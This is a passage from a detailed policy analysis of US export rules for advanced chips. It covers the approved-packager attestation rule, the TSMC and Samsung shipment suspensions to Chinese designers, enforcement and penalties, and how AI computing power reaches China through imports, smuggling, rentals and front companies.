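
BIS's concern about pressure also applies to foreign packagers' plants in China. Amkor's head office is in Arizona, but its employees in Shanghai count the dies and attach the memory. Chinese authorities could pressure them as they could employees of a Chinese packager. An attestation from head office would still depend on information from the plant.

A Chinese subsidiary probably cannot get approved status by applying separately. If Amkor's Shanghai company has its own headquarters in China, § 748.16 makes it ineligible, even though its ultimate parent is American. It could then gain the status only through Amkor's listing.

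SIA recognised this difficulty. It asked BIS to accept the parent company's attestation for packaging sites in D:5 countries if BIS did not want to approve all subsidiaries. It argued that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business without any benefit to national security. The commercial concern is reasonable, because an order that Amkor could not fill in Shanghai might go to ASE in Taiwan. But that would move the packaging out of China, which is arguably a national security benefit. And a Chinese packager could not simply take over the order, because its attestation would not count.

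BIS does not appear to have published guidance on whether an approved packager can attest to chips that it packages in China. Read literally, Note 1 allows this if the packager's listing covers its subsidiary there. SIA's request indicates that the industry did not consider the matter settled, and BIS has good grounds to reject the literal reading, given the rule's purpose.

Suppose a Taiwanese designer that is neither approved nor authorized orders a chip with 20 billion transistors from TSMC and wants Amkor to package it in Shanghai. If Amkor's listing covers the Shanghai plant, TSMC can ship the wafers there, relying on Amkor's attestation about the planned package. Otherwise, TSMC needs a license, because the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception excludes recipients in D:5 countries. TSMC could ask BIS for an advisory opinion on the plant, or the designer could have Amkor package the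 chip in South Korea.

The November 2026 rule closed the approved-packager route to unlisted designers in China, so the status of the Chinese plants now matters for unlisted designers elsewhere, mainly in Taiwan and in countries allied with the United States. Many of them can still become authorized designers and clear their chips with a data sheet, in which case the packager's location does not affect the presumption. Those that have not applied for approval by the deadline of 31 December 2026 will depend on the packaging routes, and the status of the Chinese plants will then matter more.

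## What the rule changed for ASE, Amkor and chip designers

Foundries and packagers had to comply with the January 2025 rule from 31 January. Within days, TSMC began holding back Chinese designers' chips as a result.

### TSMC's notice to Chinese designers

In early February, the Chinese semiconductor news site Jiwei reported that TSMC had notified a large group of designers in mainland China that it would suspend shipments of chips made at 16/14 nanometres and below unless a packager on the US list handled them (relayed in TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments*, 2025). Sherri Wang of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, added that TSMC would hold the goods until it received a copy of the packager's certification.

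TSMC was in effect enforcing the approved-packager route. The rule also allowed TSMC to package a Chinese customer's dies itself and attest to the transistor count, but press accounts of the notice mention only outside packagers.

Executives at several designers confirmed the notice to Jiwei, so TSMC almost certainly sent it. Wang reported that designers with an approved packager could expect minimal disruption, while those without one faced severe delays. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025), also relying on Jiwei, cited several designers who said they now had to switch packagers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said many Chinese companies had to move their packaging to approved firms. There are no public figures for how many orders moved, how long the delays lasted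 or what the new packagers charged.

Some designers could instead move from TSMC to SMIC, China's largest foundry, as DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* suggested soon after the notice. SMIC has its own 14-nanometre process, so the move was feasible for older designs. It was much less attractive for chips designed for TSMC's 5- or 3-nanometre process, which SMIC could not match.

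The notice put little of TSMC's revenue at risk. Tom's Hardware put China's share at around 8 percent in 2023, while TSMC's accounts, which sort customers by headquarters, show about 12 percent. Some of that revenue came from older processes that the rule does not cover, and TSMC kept the orders of any designer that found an approved packager. The Chinese packagers that lost those designers' business were hurt more than TSMC.

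### The cost to designers with no AI product

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor released in May 2025, is the kind of chip the packaging routes were meant to let through. TSMC makes it with a 3-nanometre process. Xiaomi says the chip has 19 billion transistors on a 109-square-millimetre die, and the area formula gives about 22 billion. Both figures are below the 30 billion limit. Because Xiaomi is a Beijing company, it could not be an approved or authorized designer. TSMC must therefore have relied on one of the packaging routes or on a license, but neither company has disclosed which.

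A phone company that already used ASE or Amkor needed only one more document. A designer that used a Chinese packager had to find a new one, have it design and test a package, and wait for a place on its production line. Switching takes longest for car chips. The industry's reliability standard, AEC-Q100, calls for new tests when packaging moves to another site, and some of them run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The carmaker then has to accept the change.

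The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would add 385 hours of work, but this covers only the paperwork. The estimate may be about right for a Taiwanese or German designer that can clear its chips with a data sheet. For a Chinese company that had to change packagers, the paperwork was probably the smallest part of the cost.

### Why ASE's growth says little about the rule

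If Chinese designers had to move work to approved packagers, ASE and Amkor should have gained from it. Neither company separately reports revenue resulting from the rule, so outsiders have to look for its effect in the overall figures.

ASE Technology Holding reported that its packaging and testing revenue rose 20.2 percent in 2025, an increase of NT$63.9 billion (about US$2 billion). TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) puts the growth at 23 percent, probably because it measures in US dollars, and attributes it mainly to ASE's advanced packaging and testing business. That business handles AI and other high-performance chips, and most designers of those chips are on the approved list and can use any packager.

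Amkor has the same approved status but grew much less. The Amkor edition of TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $6.7 billion, up 6 percent. For the first quarter of 2025, when the rule took effect, Amkor forecast revenue of $1.28 billion, 7 percent less than a year earlier. TechInsights' *Amkor Technology Q4 2024 Earnings Summary* attributes the decline mainly to a temporary gap in Amkor's work on iPhones. That gap therefore affected Amkor's revenue that quarter more than any orders the rule brought in.

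The timing also suggests that AI demand drove ASE's growth. Designers that had to change packagers would mostly have done so in 2025, giving ASE a one-time rise, but its growth accelerated in 2026. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about 14 percent higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose 44.8 percent to NT$244.16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *ASE Technology Q3 Revenue Rises 44.8% as Packaging Accounts for About Half* (2026).

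Packagers without approved status are expanding too. In *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push*, Flora Wang (2026) lists King Yuan Electronics and Tong Hsing alongside ASE and SPIL among the Taiwanese companies adding capacity outside Taiwan and China. She cites AI demand and geopolitical risk as the reasons. King Yuan and Tong Hsing are not on the US list, so the ability to attest cannot explain their expansion.

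The rule may have brought ASE and Amkor some Chinese customers, but both companies' growth would look much the same if it hadn't.

The same boom makes it hard to blame the rule for delays. Liu (2026) reported in *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity* that packaging and testing had become the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain by June 2026. Designers in Taiwan, Europe and the United States called the shortage worse than expected, and most of them did not need an approved packager to clear their chips. For small Chinese designers, however, the shortage and the rule made each other worse. They could use only the packagers on the list, several of which only test chips, and had to compete with much larger customers for capacity at the others.

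### Industry's complaints and BIS's response

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained about this kind of burden in its March 2025 comments. Besides the exemptions for small chips and test chips, it asked BIS to publish answers to common questions quickly, because companies could not tell how to apply several technical terms. It argued there was a "significant delta" between typical commercial chips and the chips that worried BIS, which had more than 30 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

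SIA complained partly about the paperwork for multi-project wafers, which carry prototypes for several customers. Each production run can include many designs, and the foundry has to overcome the presumption for each one. If BIS would not exempt these wafers, SIA suggested letting the foundry attest that each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if another company does the packaging. This would have spared start-ups from finding an approved packager for a few hundred prototypes. It would also have brought back the problem that led BIS to involve packagers, though the risk is small for a few hundred dies.

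SIA also argued against US export controls more broadly, saying that about 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas and that the controls lead foreign customers to design American technology out of their products. This argument is less persuasive against the foundry rule than against controls on American products, because TSMC and Samsung must also apply the presumption. A designer can avoid the presumption by moving to a Chinese foundry, but for the most advanced chips it would have to accept an inferior process. Many of the large American chip companies that SIA represents are approved designers, so much of the rule's burden falls on other companies.

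BIS has since given designers more time to apply for approval, but it does not appear to have adopted SIA's proposed exemptions. The November 2026 rule instead narrowed the packaging routes. Morrison Foerster advised designers, foundries and packagers to consider raising concerns while that rule is open for comment.

### The suspensions of November 2026

The November rule had a faster and broader effect than the January one. On 19 November, the day it took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would stop shipping some processors pending US licenses. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, summarised the report for Korean readers. Until then, some Chinese companies had received their chips without a license after independent packaging and testing firms confirmed that the chips were outside the controls. This is good evidence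 that Chinese designers had used the approved-packager route.

TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a license, two people familiar with its new guidance told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said Chinese designers can generally use only the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

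The older processes are a poor substitute. A car chip with 12 billion transistors needs about 130 square millimetres of silicon at 7 nanometres, at the density in BIS's formula. At 28 nanometres, where outside estimates put the density at around 15 million transistors per square millimetre, it would need about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest die a lithography machine can print, and would use far more power. A modern phone processor made at 28 nanometres would not fit on one die.

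The conditions on HBM and advanced packaging go further than the presumption requires. TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes use flat transistors, so the presumption does not cover chips made with them, whatever the package contains. TSMC may want a margin of safety, because a package with many older dies could still exceed the 3A090.a limit on total processing performance.

A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The chips may have been small enough for a packager to attest truthfully that they were within the January rule's size limit. If so, the rule had limited the size of Chinese AI chips made at TSMC without stopping their production.

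The suspensions also affect chips with no connection to AI data centers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists processors for phones, televisions and cars. The text of the January rule had no exemption for chips with non-AI uses, although several reports say that BIS abolished one. A packager's attestation had a similar effect for any product with fewer than 30 billion transistors.

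An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production. US rules give agencies up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, and BIS can pause that period while it waits for information. That is a long wait for a phone processor, which typically has a successor within a year. The source's prediction of approval is optimistic given BIS's published policy, which presumes denial for Chinese-designed chips shipped from Taiwan or South Korea. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day grace period, but it covers only qualifying shipments that were already in transit.

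TSMC had also put several non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked its compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters reports that TSMC checks a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States. Checking major shareholders goes beyond the rule, which depends only on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

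Uncertainty about the rule's reach may explain part of this caution. In *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, published in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, 이 (2026) wrote that foundries and packagers now need a license to ship certain chips from unlisted designers to any country. That is broadly right for companies headquartered in China, but it conflicts with Morrison Foerster's account in the case of a Singaporean designer whose chips go to Germany. A foundry that is unsure which reading BIS will apply loses less by delaying a shipment than by sending it illegally.

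### What Samsung and the Korean packagers could lose

The Electronic Times report by 이, published two days before the rule took effect, warned that it would harm both Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. Samsung is probably more exposed than TSMC. It had about 7 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, compared with about 70 percent for TSMC, so losing a Chinese order of the same size would hurt Samsung much more.

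The Financial Times named two of Samsung's Chinese customers: Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Kunlun's first chip, which Samsung began to mass-produce in 2020, combined a 14-nanometre die with HBM in a package that Samsung made itself. Samsung is a foundry that also appears on the approved list, so it could have used either packaging route for such orders, but the November rule closed both. 박 notes, however, that Samsung had not stopped all shipments to the two companies and that the scale of the suspension was unconfirmed, so any estimate of its lost revenue would be a guess.

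The rule affects the other five Korean companies on the approved list to different degrees. Nepes and SFA Semicon package chips and can lose orders directly. Doosan Tesna, a test house, will have less to test if Samsung makes fewer chips for Chinese customers. Steco and LB Semicon should notice little change, because most display drivers use older processes that the presumption doesn't cover.

Investors in Taiwan were less worried. 三立新聞網's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*, published on 18 November, reported that local analysts expected more uncertainty over supply-chain checks in the short term but little damage to Taiwan's chip industry. They saw the ability to comply as a long-term advantage for TSMC and ASE. The analysts gave this view before the suspensions became public, but it is still plausible for ASE, whose growth depends on AI chips from approved designers rather than on small Chinese orders.

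### Whether a packager gains by refusing a doubtful order

A packager earns money only from orders it accepts. Its customer is the designer whose chip's transistors it has to count, much as a company pays the auditor who checks its accounts. If ASE refuses a doubtful order, the designer can take it to another approved packager that may ask fewer questions.

For a civil violation, BIS can fine a company about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law. Suppose a packager charges $10 million for an illegal order and makes a profit of $2 million. If BIS counts only the packaging fee as the transaction value, the maximum fine is $20 million, and the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of having to pay it is above 10 percent. If BIS counts the full value of the chips, say $50 million, the maximum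 fine is $100 million and the chance only has to be above 2 percent.

But a packager can rarely be certain that a doubtful order is illegal. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the customer is lying, those break-even figures rise to 50 percent and 10 percent. A fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent unless BIS catches a large share of false statements or values the transaction at the full price of the chips.

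The threat of losing approved status adds to the deterrent, but its strength depends on how much business the status brings. Between January 2025 and November 2026, approval gave a packager access to Chinese designers that manufactured at TSMC, a market closed to Chinese rivals such as JCET. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes how those rivals have meanwhile moved into AI packaging at home. The November rule removed most of the advantage of approval. The remaining benefit is mainly work for unlisted designers in Taiwan and allied countries, which may increase after the application deadline of 31 December 2026. The rule therefore reduced the number of risky orders that packagers can accept, but it also made approved status less valuable to keep.

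For ASE and Amkor, relationships with large customers probably matter more than the list. If a case of diversion became public, they could lose the trust of designers such as Nvidia and AMD, whose orders are worth far more than an unknown start-up's. A small packager that depends on a few customers has less to lose from such a case and more reason to keep a doubtful customer.

During the present shortage, a packager with a full production line also loses almost nothing by refusing a customer, because it can give the place to another. But even a growing packager can have spare capacity: ASE used only about 80 percent of its packaging and testing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If demand for AI chips falls and more lines stand idle, packagers will lose more by refusing customers and will have a stronger incentive to accept their explanations.

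## How the government can check a packager's statement

An approved packager gives its attestation to the foundry or keeps it on file for its own shipments. It does not have to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a copy or regular reports on the chips it has counted. To check a count, BIS has to start from other companies' reports or ask the packager for its records.

### What the foundries' reports leave out

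The foundries' quarterly reports on authorized designers are of limited help. The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security does not require foundries to report the packager's name, the number of dies per package, the transistor count or the delivery address. An official could learn from a report that a Taiwanese start-up bought 300,000 dies, but not who packaged them or how.

The reports also do not cover most of the chips that depend on a packager's count, because foundries do not have to report on designers that are neither approved nor authorized. This gap will probably grow when designers that miss the 31 December 2026 deadline lose their authorized status. Foundries can then stop reporting on those designers, whose chips will start to need a packaging attestation at the same time.

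The vetting form that accompanies each report is more useful for finding front companies than for checking counts. It has 21 yes-or-no questions, including whether the customer lacks a website, whether its phone number has the wrong country code, whether its senior engineers also work for a blacklisted company and whether the order is too large for a company of its size. A front company can quickly set up a website, but it will find it harder to explain why a firm with ten employees wants thousands of wafers.

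### What BIS can ask a packager for

US export regulations require companies, including those outside the United States, to keep transaction records for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. The January rule added applications for approved status and the foundries' vetting forms to the list of required records. It did not add attestations, but the general duty to keep export documents very probably covers them. TSMC has also demanded copies of packagers' certifications, so the foundry should have them too.

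A packager's production records are better evidence than its statement. They normally include an assembly drawing showing the position of every die, a map of the working dies on each wafer, and orders for the bases the dies sit on. An inspector can use these to work out how many dies went into each package. To confirm which manufacturing process the foundry used, the inspector also needs the foundry's records.

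BIS can also visit the plant. A packager that never agreed in writing to on-site reviews still has a strong reason to let inspectors in, because BIS can remove it from the list. Inspectors can measure dies and X-ray packages, but they see only what is in the plant that day. In China, they also need the commerce ministry's cooperation. Under a 2022 policy, BIS can restrict exports to a company if its government blocks a visit for more than 60 days.

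If BIS finds something worrying but inconclusive, for example in the licensing and trade data it monitors, it can require the packager to start reporting. This is milder than removing a company from the list, which would disrupt all the orders that depend on its attestations.

### Comparing wafers, packages and finished products

The simplest check is to compare the number of dies a packager receives with the number of packages it ships. Suppose a foundry sends 300,000 working dies with 13.65 billion transistors each, and the packager attests that each package contains two dies, or 27.3 billion transistors. The packager should then ship about 150,000 packages. If it ships only 75,000, it has either scrapped half the dies or put four in each package, for 54.6 billion transistors per package.

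Packaging losses, reportedly about a quarter for Huawei's Ascend 910C, make this comparison less reliable. A packager that falsely claimed a similar loss on the 300,000 dies could hide 75,000 of them, enough for 18,750 packages with four dies each. Inspectors would have to examine the scrap or the scrap records to detect the false claim.

BIS could compare the packager's records with the foundry's to find out whether a customer had told the packager the wrong manufacturing process. But it would need both companies' records, and a second foundry's if the package also contained that foundry's die. BIS could not tell from these records whether the customer later had someone combine several finished packages into a larger product.

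A teardown can reveal this because the laboratory starts with the product in the form people use. It can open the package, count and measure the dies, and identify the manufacturing process under an electron microscope. That is enough to repeat a calculation made with BIS's area formula.

But teardowns often come late, as the one that exposed the Ascend dies did. The laboratory also needs a sample, which is hard to get if the chips go straight into Chinese data centers. And a teardown may not show who packaged the chip.

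Transistor counts close to the limit are hard to prove false by any method. Without official transistor densities, a packager could defend using the lowest outside estimate. If the packager counted from the design file instead, a laboratory could not repeat the count without that file. BIS therefore has a much better chance of catching a packager that hides an extra die than one that picks a low density estimate.

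### Who is liable for a false count

The exporter is responsible for having any license the chip needs. The exporter is usually the foundry when wafers leave a foundry, and the packager when finished chips leave a packager.

A packager can be liable even if a customer deceived it, because a civil penalty does not require proof of knowledge. Suppose the customer names the wrong manufacturing process, the packager attests to a count that is far too low, and the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090.a. If the packager then ships the chip to China without a license, it has broken the rules. BIS can consider how carefully the packager checked and whether it reported the problem itself, so an honest mistake should bring a much smaller penalty than a deliberate violation.

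The customer is liable too, because the regulations forbid causing someone else's violation or making false statements to bring about an export. But if the customer is a front company, it may have no assets and may disappear before BIS can act. The packager and the foundry are easier to penalise because they have factories and bank accounts and need US equipment.

The foundry's position is less clear if it relied on a packager's false attestation, because BIS did not promise that the foundry would be safe in that case. A foundry that shipped dies for a 3A090.a chip could still face a civil case, although its reliance on a company that the US government had vetted would be a strong argument for leniency.

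The heavier penalties depend mainly on what a company knew. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If the foundry's shipping papers describe a 7-nanometre wafer and the packager uses the customer's figure of 16 nanometres, the packager will struggle to claim that it did not know.

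Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a wilful violation, a court can also impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence individuals to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports under US jurisdiction and bars others from supplying it with such goods. A denial order could hurt a packager more than a fine, since many use test machines from American companies such as Teradyne.

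### The inquiry into TSMC

The US inquiry into TSMC over the Ascend dies shows roughly what a large case could cost. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Huawei reportedly paid about $500 million for the wafers, and the civil maximum is twice the value of the transaction, which also comes to about $1 billion.

A settlement could be much smaller. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of foreign-made drives without a license. At the same rate, about 27 percent of the value of the sales, TSMC would pay about $136 million. Even a $1 billion penalty would equal only about three days of TSMC's 2025 revenue, though it would be a serious loss for most packagers.

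The inquiry has been slow. In August 2026, 22 months after TSMC told the US government about the diversion, the House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter that still described the $1 billion penalty as a possibility. According to the letter, TSMC had also cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. The threat of a penalty may therefore have changed TSMC's behaviour before the government imposed one, but a penalty this slow is less likely to deter a small packager that expects to profit from an order within months.

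### BIS's staff and the case for relying on vetting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few investigators for the number of exports it oversees. In a speech before 2025, a former head of export enforcement at BIS said it had about 150 agents and 40 analysts. The United States had more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses in 2021, or nearly 170,000 for each agent or analyst. That total excludes shipments between foreign companies, such as chips going from a Taiwanese packager to Malaysia. BIS also had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024.

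Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reported in July 2026 that BIS had requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year and that Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the bureau, wanted more than 300 additional enforcement positions. Those positions would more than double the number of agents and analysts given in the speech. They would not necessarily lead to more inspections of packagers, because the new staff would also have to cover smuggling, data centers and exports to Russia and Iran. Legis1 also reported that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List for eight months during trade talks with China, which critics took as a sign that enforcement had become less important than diplomacy, a problem that more staff would not solve.

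The former head of enforcement concluded that BIS could not protect American technology "through investigation alone", which is a good argument for vetting packagers in advance. BIS does not have to inspect every shipment if it can choose companies with good compliance records and a lot to lose. A false die count would also be hard to keep secret inside a large packager, because engineers, machine operators and purchasing staff all know how many dies go into a package.

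TSMC's conduct is some evidence that deterrence works. It held back Chinese designers' chips within days of the January rule taking effect, and in November 2026 its checks on customers went further than the new rule required. But TSMC was under investigation and can afford to lose most of its Chinese customers, so a small packager may not be as careful.

Approved packagers are also much easier to inspect than exporters in general. There are only 24 of them, and several do little or no work that needs an attestation. In recent years, BIS has made more than a thousand visits to foreign companies annually. It could check each important packager once a year without a large increase in staff, as long as some inspectors understood chip packaging.

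### The 2026 dispute over whether BIS was enforcing the rule

By 2026, members of Congress from both parties doubted that BIS was enforcing the January foundry rule at all, because the rule's worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a license to send advanced AI chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it did not mention the foundry rule.

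The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that BIS had never formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and that confusion about the policy could have led companies to break the rules by accident. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, criticised the guidance for not requiring chip producers to ensure that their orders did not reach Chinese subsidiaries abroad. A week later, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Andy Kim asked for tighter rules to stop companies such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for those subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

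Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went further in a letter to Kessler on 17 July. She argued that BIS had accidentally removed the license requirement that made the foundry rule work. She cited a set of questions and answers BIS published in June as evidence that it knew about the problem. BIS first posted the document under a file name that referred to the foundry rule, then changed the name without explanation. The document did not address the rule. This suggests that BIS had considered giving guidance on the rule, but does not show why it decided against doing so.

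Warren asked for all quarterly foundry reports and vetting forms since May 2025, and for anything BIS had written to foundries or packagers about whether they needed a license. By law, BIS must give such information to the senior minority member of the relevant committee on request. The documents would show whether foundries had kept reporting after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. They would reveal much less about packagers' counts, which the reports do not include.

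The best-known call for enforcement came from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. In a letter of 6 August, reported by Reuters, he asked BIS to confirm that the rule was still in effect. He warned that foundries might otherwise conclude they could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China, and cited the Ascend dies as an example of what could follow.

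The Ascend case is weak evidence for this gap, because it involved a designer in Beijing and dies that probably needed a license even before the rule. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the January rule since it took effect, and he asked BIS whether it had found any diversion. Both letters make a good case that the law was unclear, but neither identifies a shipment that got through as a result.

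Kessler had partly answered the concern in July. According to Warren, he told Congress that a manufacturer would violate US controls if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company, but he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement. His answer did not address the purpose of the presumption, which is to make the foundry or packager produce evidence before it ships. Without the presumption, BIS may have to find out after shipment that the customer was a front. The Commerce Department had not responded to questions about Moolenaar's letter by 10 August, according to *美共和党议员敦促严查先进芯片订单 堵塞出口管制漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

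### Proposals for stronger checks

Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. In November 2026, BIS rescinded the rule but also removed the worldwide requirement. Moolenaar still called the new rule "an important step" in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

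A worldwide requirement would have given BIS more opportunities to check a chip. But it would not have made the attestation more accurate, and would have brought back a lot of paperwork for ordinary chips.

In its summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that foreign foundries, chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in Country Group D:5. BIS tied this duty to the new controls on remote access to data centers, so it is unclear how far a packager must apply it to an order for small chips. In the rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. This gives the governments of Taiwan and Malaysia their own reason to inspect packagers. Taiwan already had some reason, because it had added Huawei and the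 Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025.

Neither Moolenaar nor Warren proposed regular reports from packagers or independent audits of their counts. BIS could introduce reports fairly easily. A quarterly report could list each attested product, its designer, the number and size of its dies, the manufacturing process and density used, the number of packages shipped and their destinations. The packager already needs most of this information to make the count. BIS placed the reporting duty on foundries because there are few of them, and that reason applies almost as well to a list of 24 packagers. Packagers' reports would also cover the unlisted designers that foundries' reports omit.

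If a packager lied consistently, BIS could not detect it from reports alone. BIS already requires an independent laboratory to test H200-class chips before export to China (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026), and it could adapt that policy for attested packages. A laboratory could open a few randomly chosen samples of each product and measure the dies. This would be cheaper than testing every shipment, and the packager would not know in advance which packages the laboratory would open. The laboratory would find extra dies and false claims about the manufacturing process, but it would also have to run the chips to find any that met the transistor limit and still exceeded the performance limits.

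## How chips can reach China without passing an approved packager

A packager's transistor count matters only when a designer cannot vouch for its own chip and the shipment would need a license if the chip fell under 3A090.a. Chinese companies get most of their AI computing power in other ways, by importing chips that US rules allow, buying smuggled servers, renting processors in foreign data centers and using processors made in China.

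### How much computing power each route supplies

The fullest comparison is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in the newsletter ChinaTalk (April 2026). It counts chips in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H200 counts as one H100e because it is as fast as an H100 by this measure.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
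|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The figures for legal imports and Chinese chips are based mostly on company reports and data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI computing power. To estimate rented chips and chips smuggled in 2025, Zakaria set a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and had a computer draw from those ranges 200,000 times. The results are sensitive to new information, as when news of a single criminal case raised the 2025 smuggling estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

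Two other figures support the rough size of the total. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and reached about 2.8 million H100e as well. A reader of the newsletter pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the table's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

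The legal imports are all Nvidia and AMD chips and do not depend on packagers' counts. H20s, which Nvidia sold to China until April 2025, provide nearly half of their computing power. The table leaves out the H200s that the United States has allowed case by case since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that those shipments had stalled. EconoTimes has since reported that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. If these were all H200s and all of them arrived, they would add almost as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in the table combined.

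### Front companies that qualify as designers

A Chinese buyer could use the designer route by setting up a design company in Taiwan or Japan, hiding who controls it and understating the chip's speed. No packager would have to count the transistors, so the main safeguard is vetting of the customer by the foundry or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Chinese companies already have commercial reasons to set up abroad. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes technology and chip companies that register in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. This arrangement is not evasion in itself, and since November 2026 an unapproved designer in Singapore has been unable to use any of the three routes. A front company now has more reason to choose Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, where it could still use all three routes if nobody discovered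 its owner.

No public case involves an approved or authorized designer that turned out to be a front, and nobody has published an estimate of how many chips have reached China through such fronts. Sophgo, a Beijing company, would not have qualified as either kind of designer, but its order shows how much a single foundry customer can obtain. TSMC delivered more than 2 million dies. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910B as about a third of an H100, so those dies could supply some 670,000 H100 equivalents before packaging losses, about 50% more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

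### AI servers diverted after packaging

Nvidia openly sells the H200 as a data center chip above the 3A090.a limits, so no packager needs to count its transistors. The foundry and packager can lawfully finish the chip, and a server maker can lawfully install it. The violation comes later, when someone who bought the server for use in another country sends it to China.

The known cases differ greatly in how much prosecutors have proved. One of the best-proved involves a company called Hao Global, where a plea deal concerned 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

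The largest US case still consists mostly of unproven charges. In March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Supermicro. They charged him and two others with routing about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Supermicro calls itself a victim of the scheme and says its internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of it.

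According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and brokers sent most of them on to China. But the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought about 29,000 H100e.

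In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. They allege that the group used forged data center inspection records to clear the servers for shipment. Gerut reports that 74 of the servers reached China and customs officers intercepted the rest. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers would have held about 590 B300s. The defendants include two former employees of Supermicro's Taiwanese business and one of Nvidia's.

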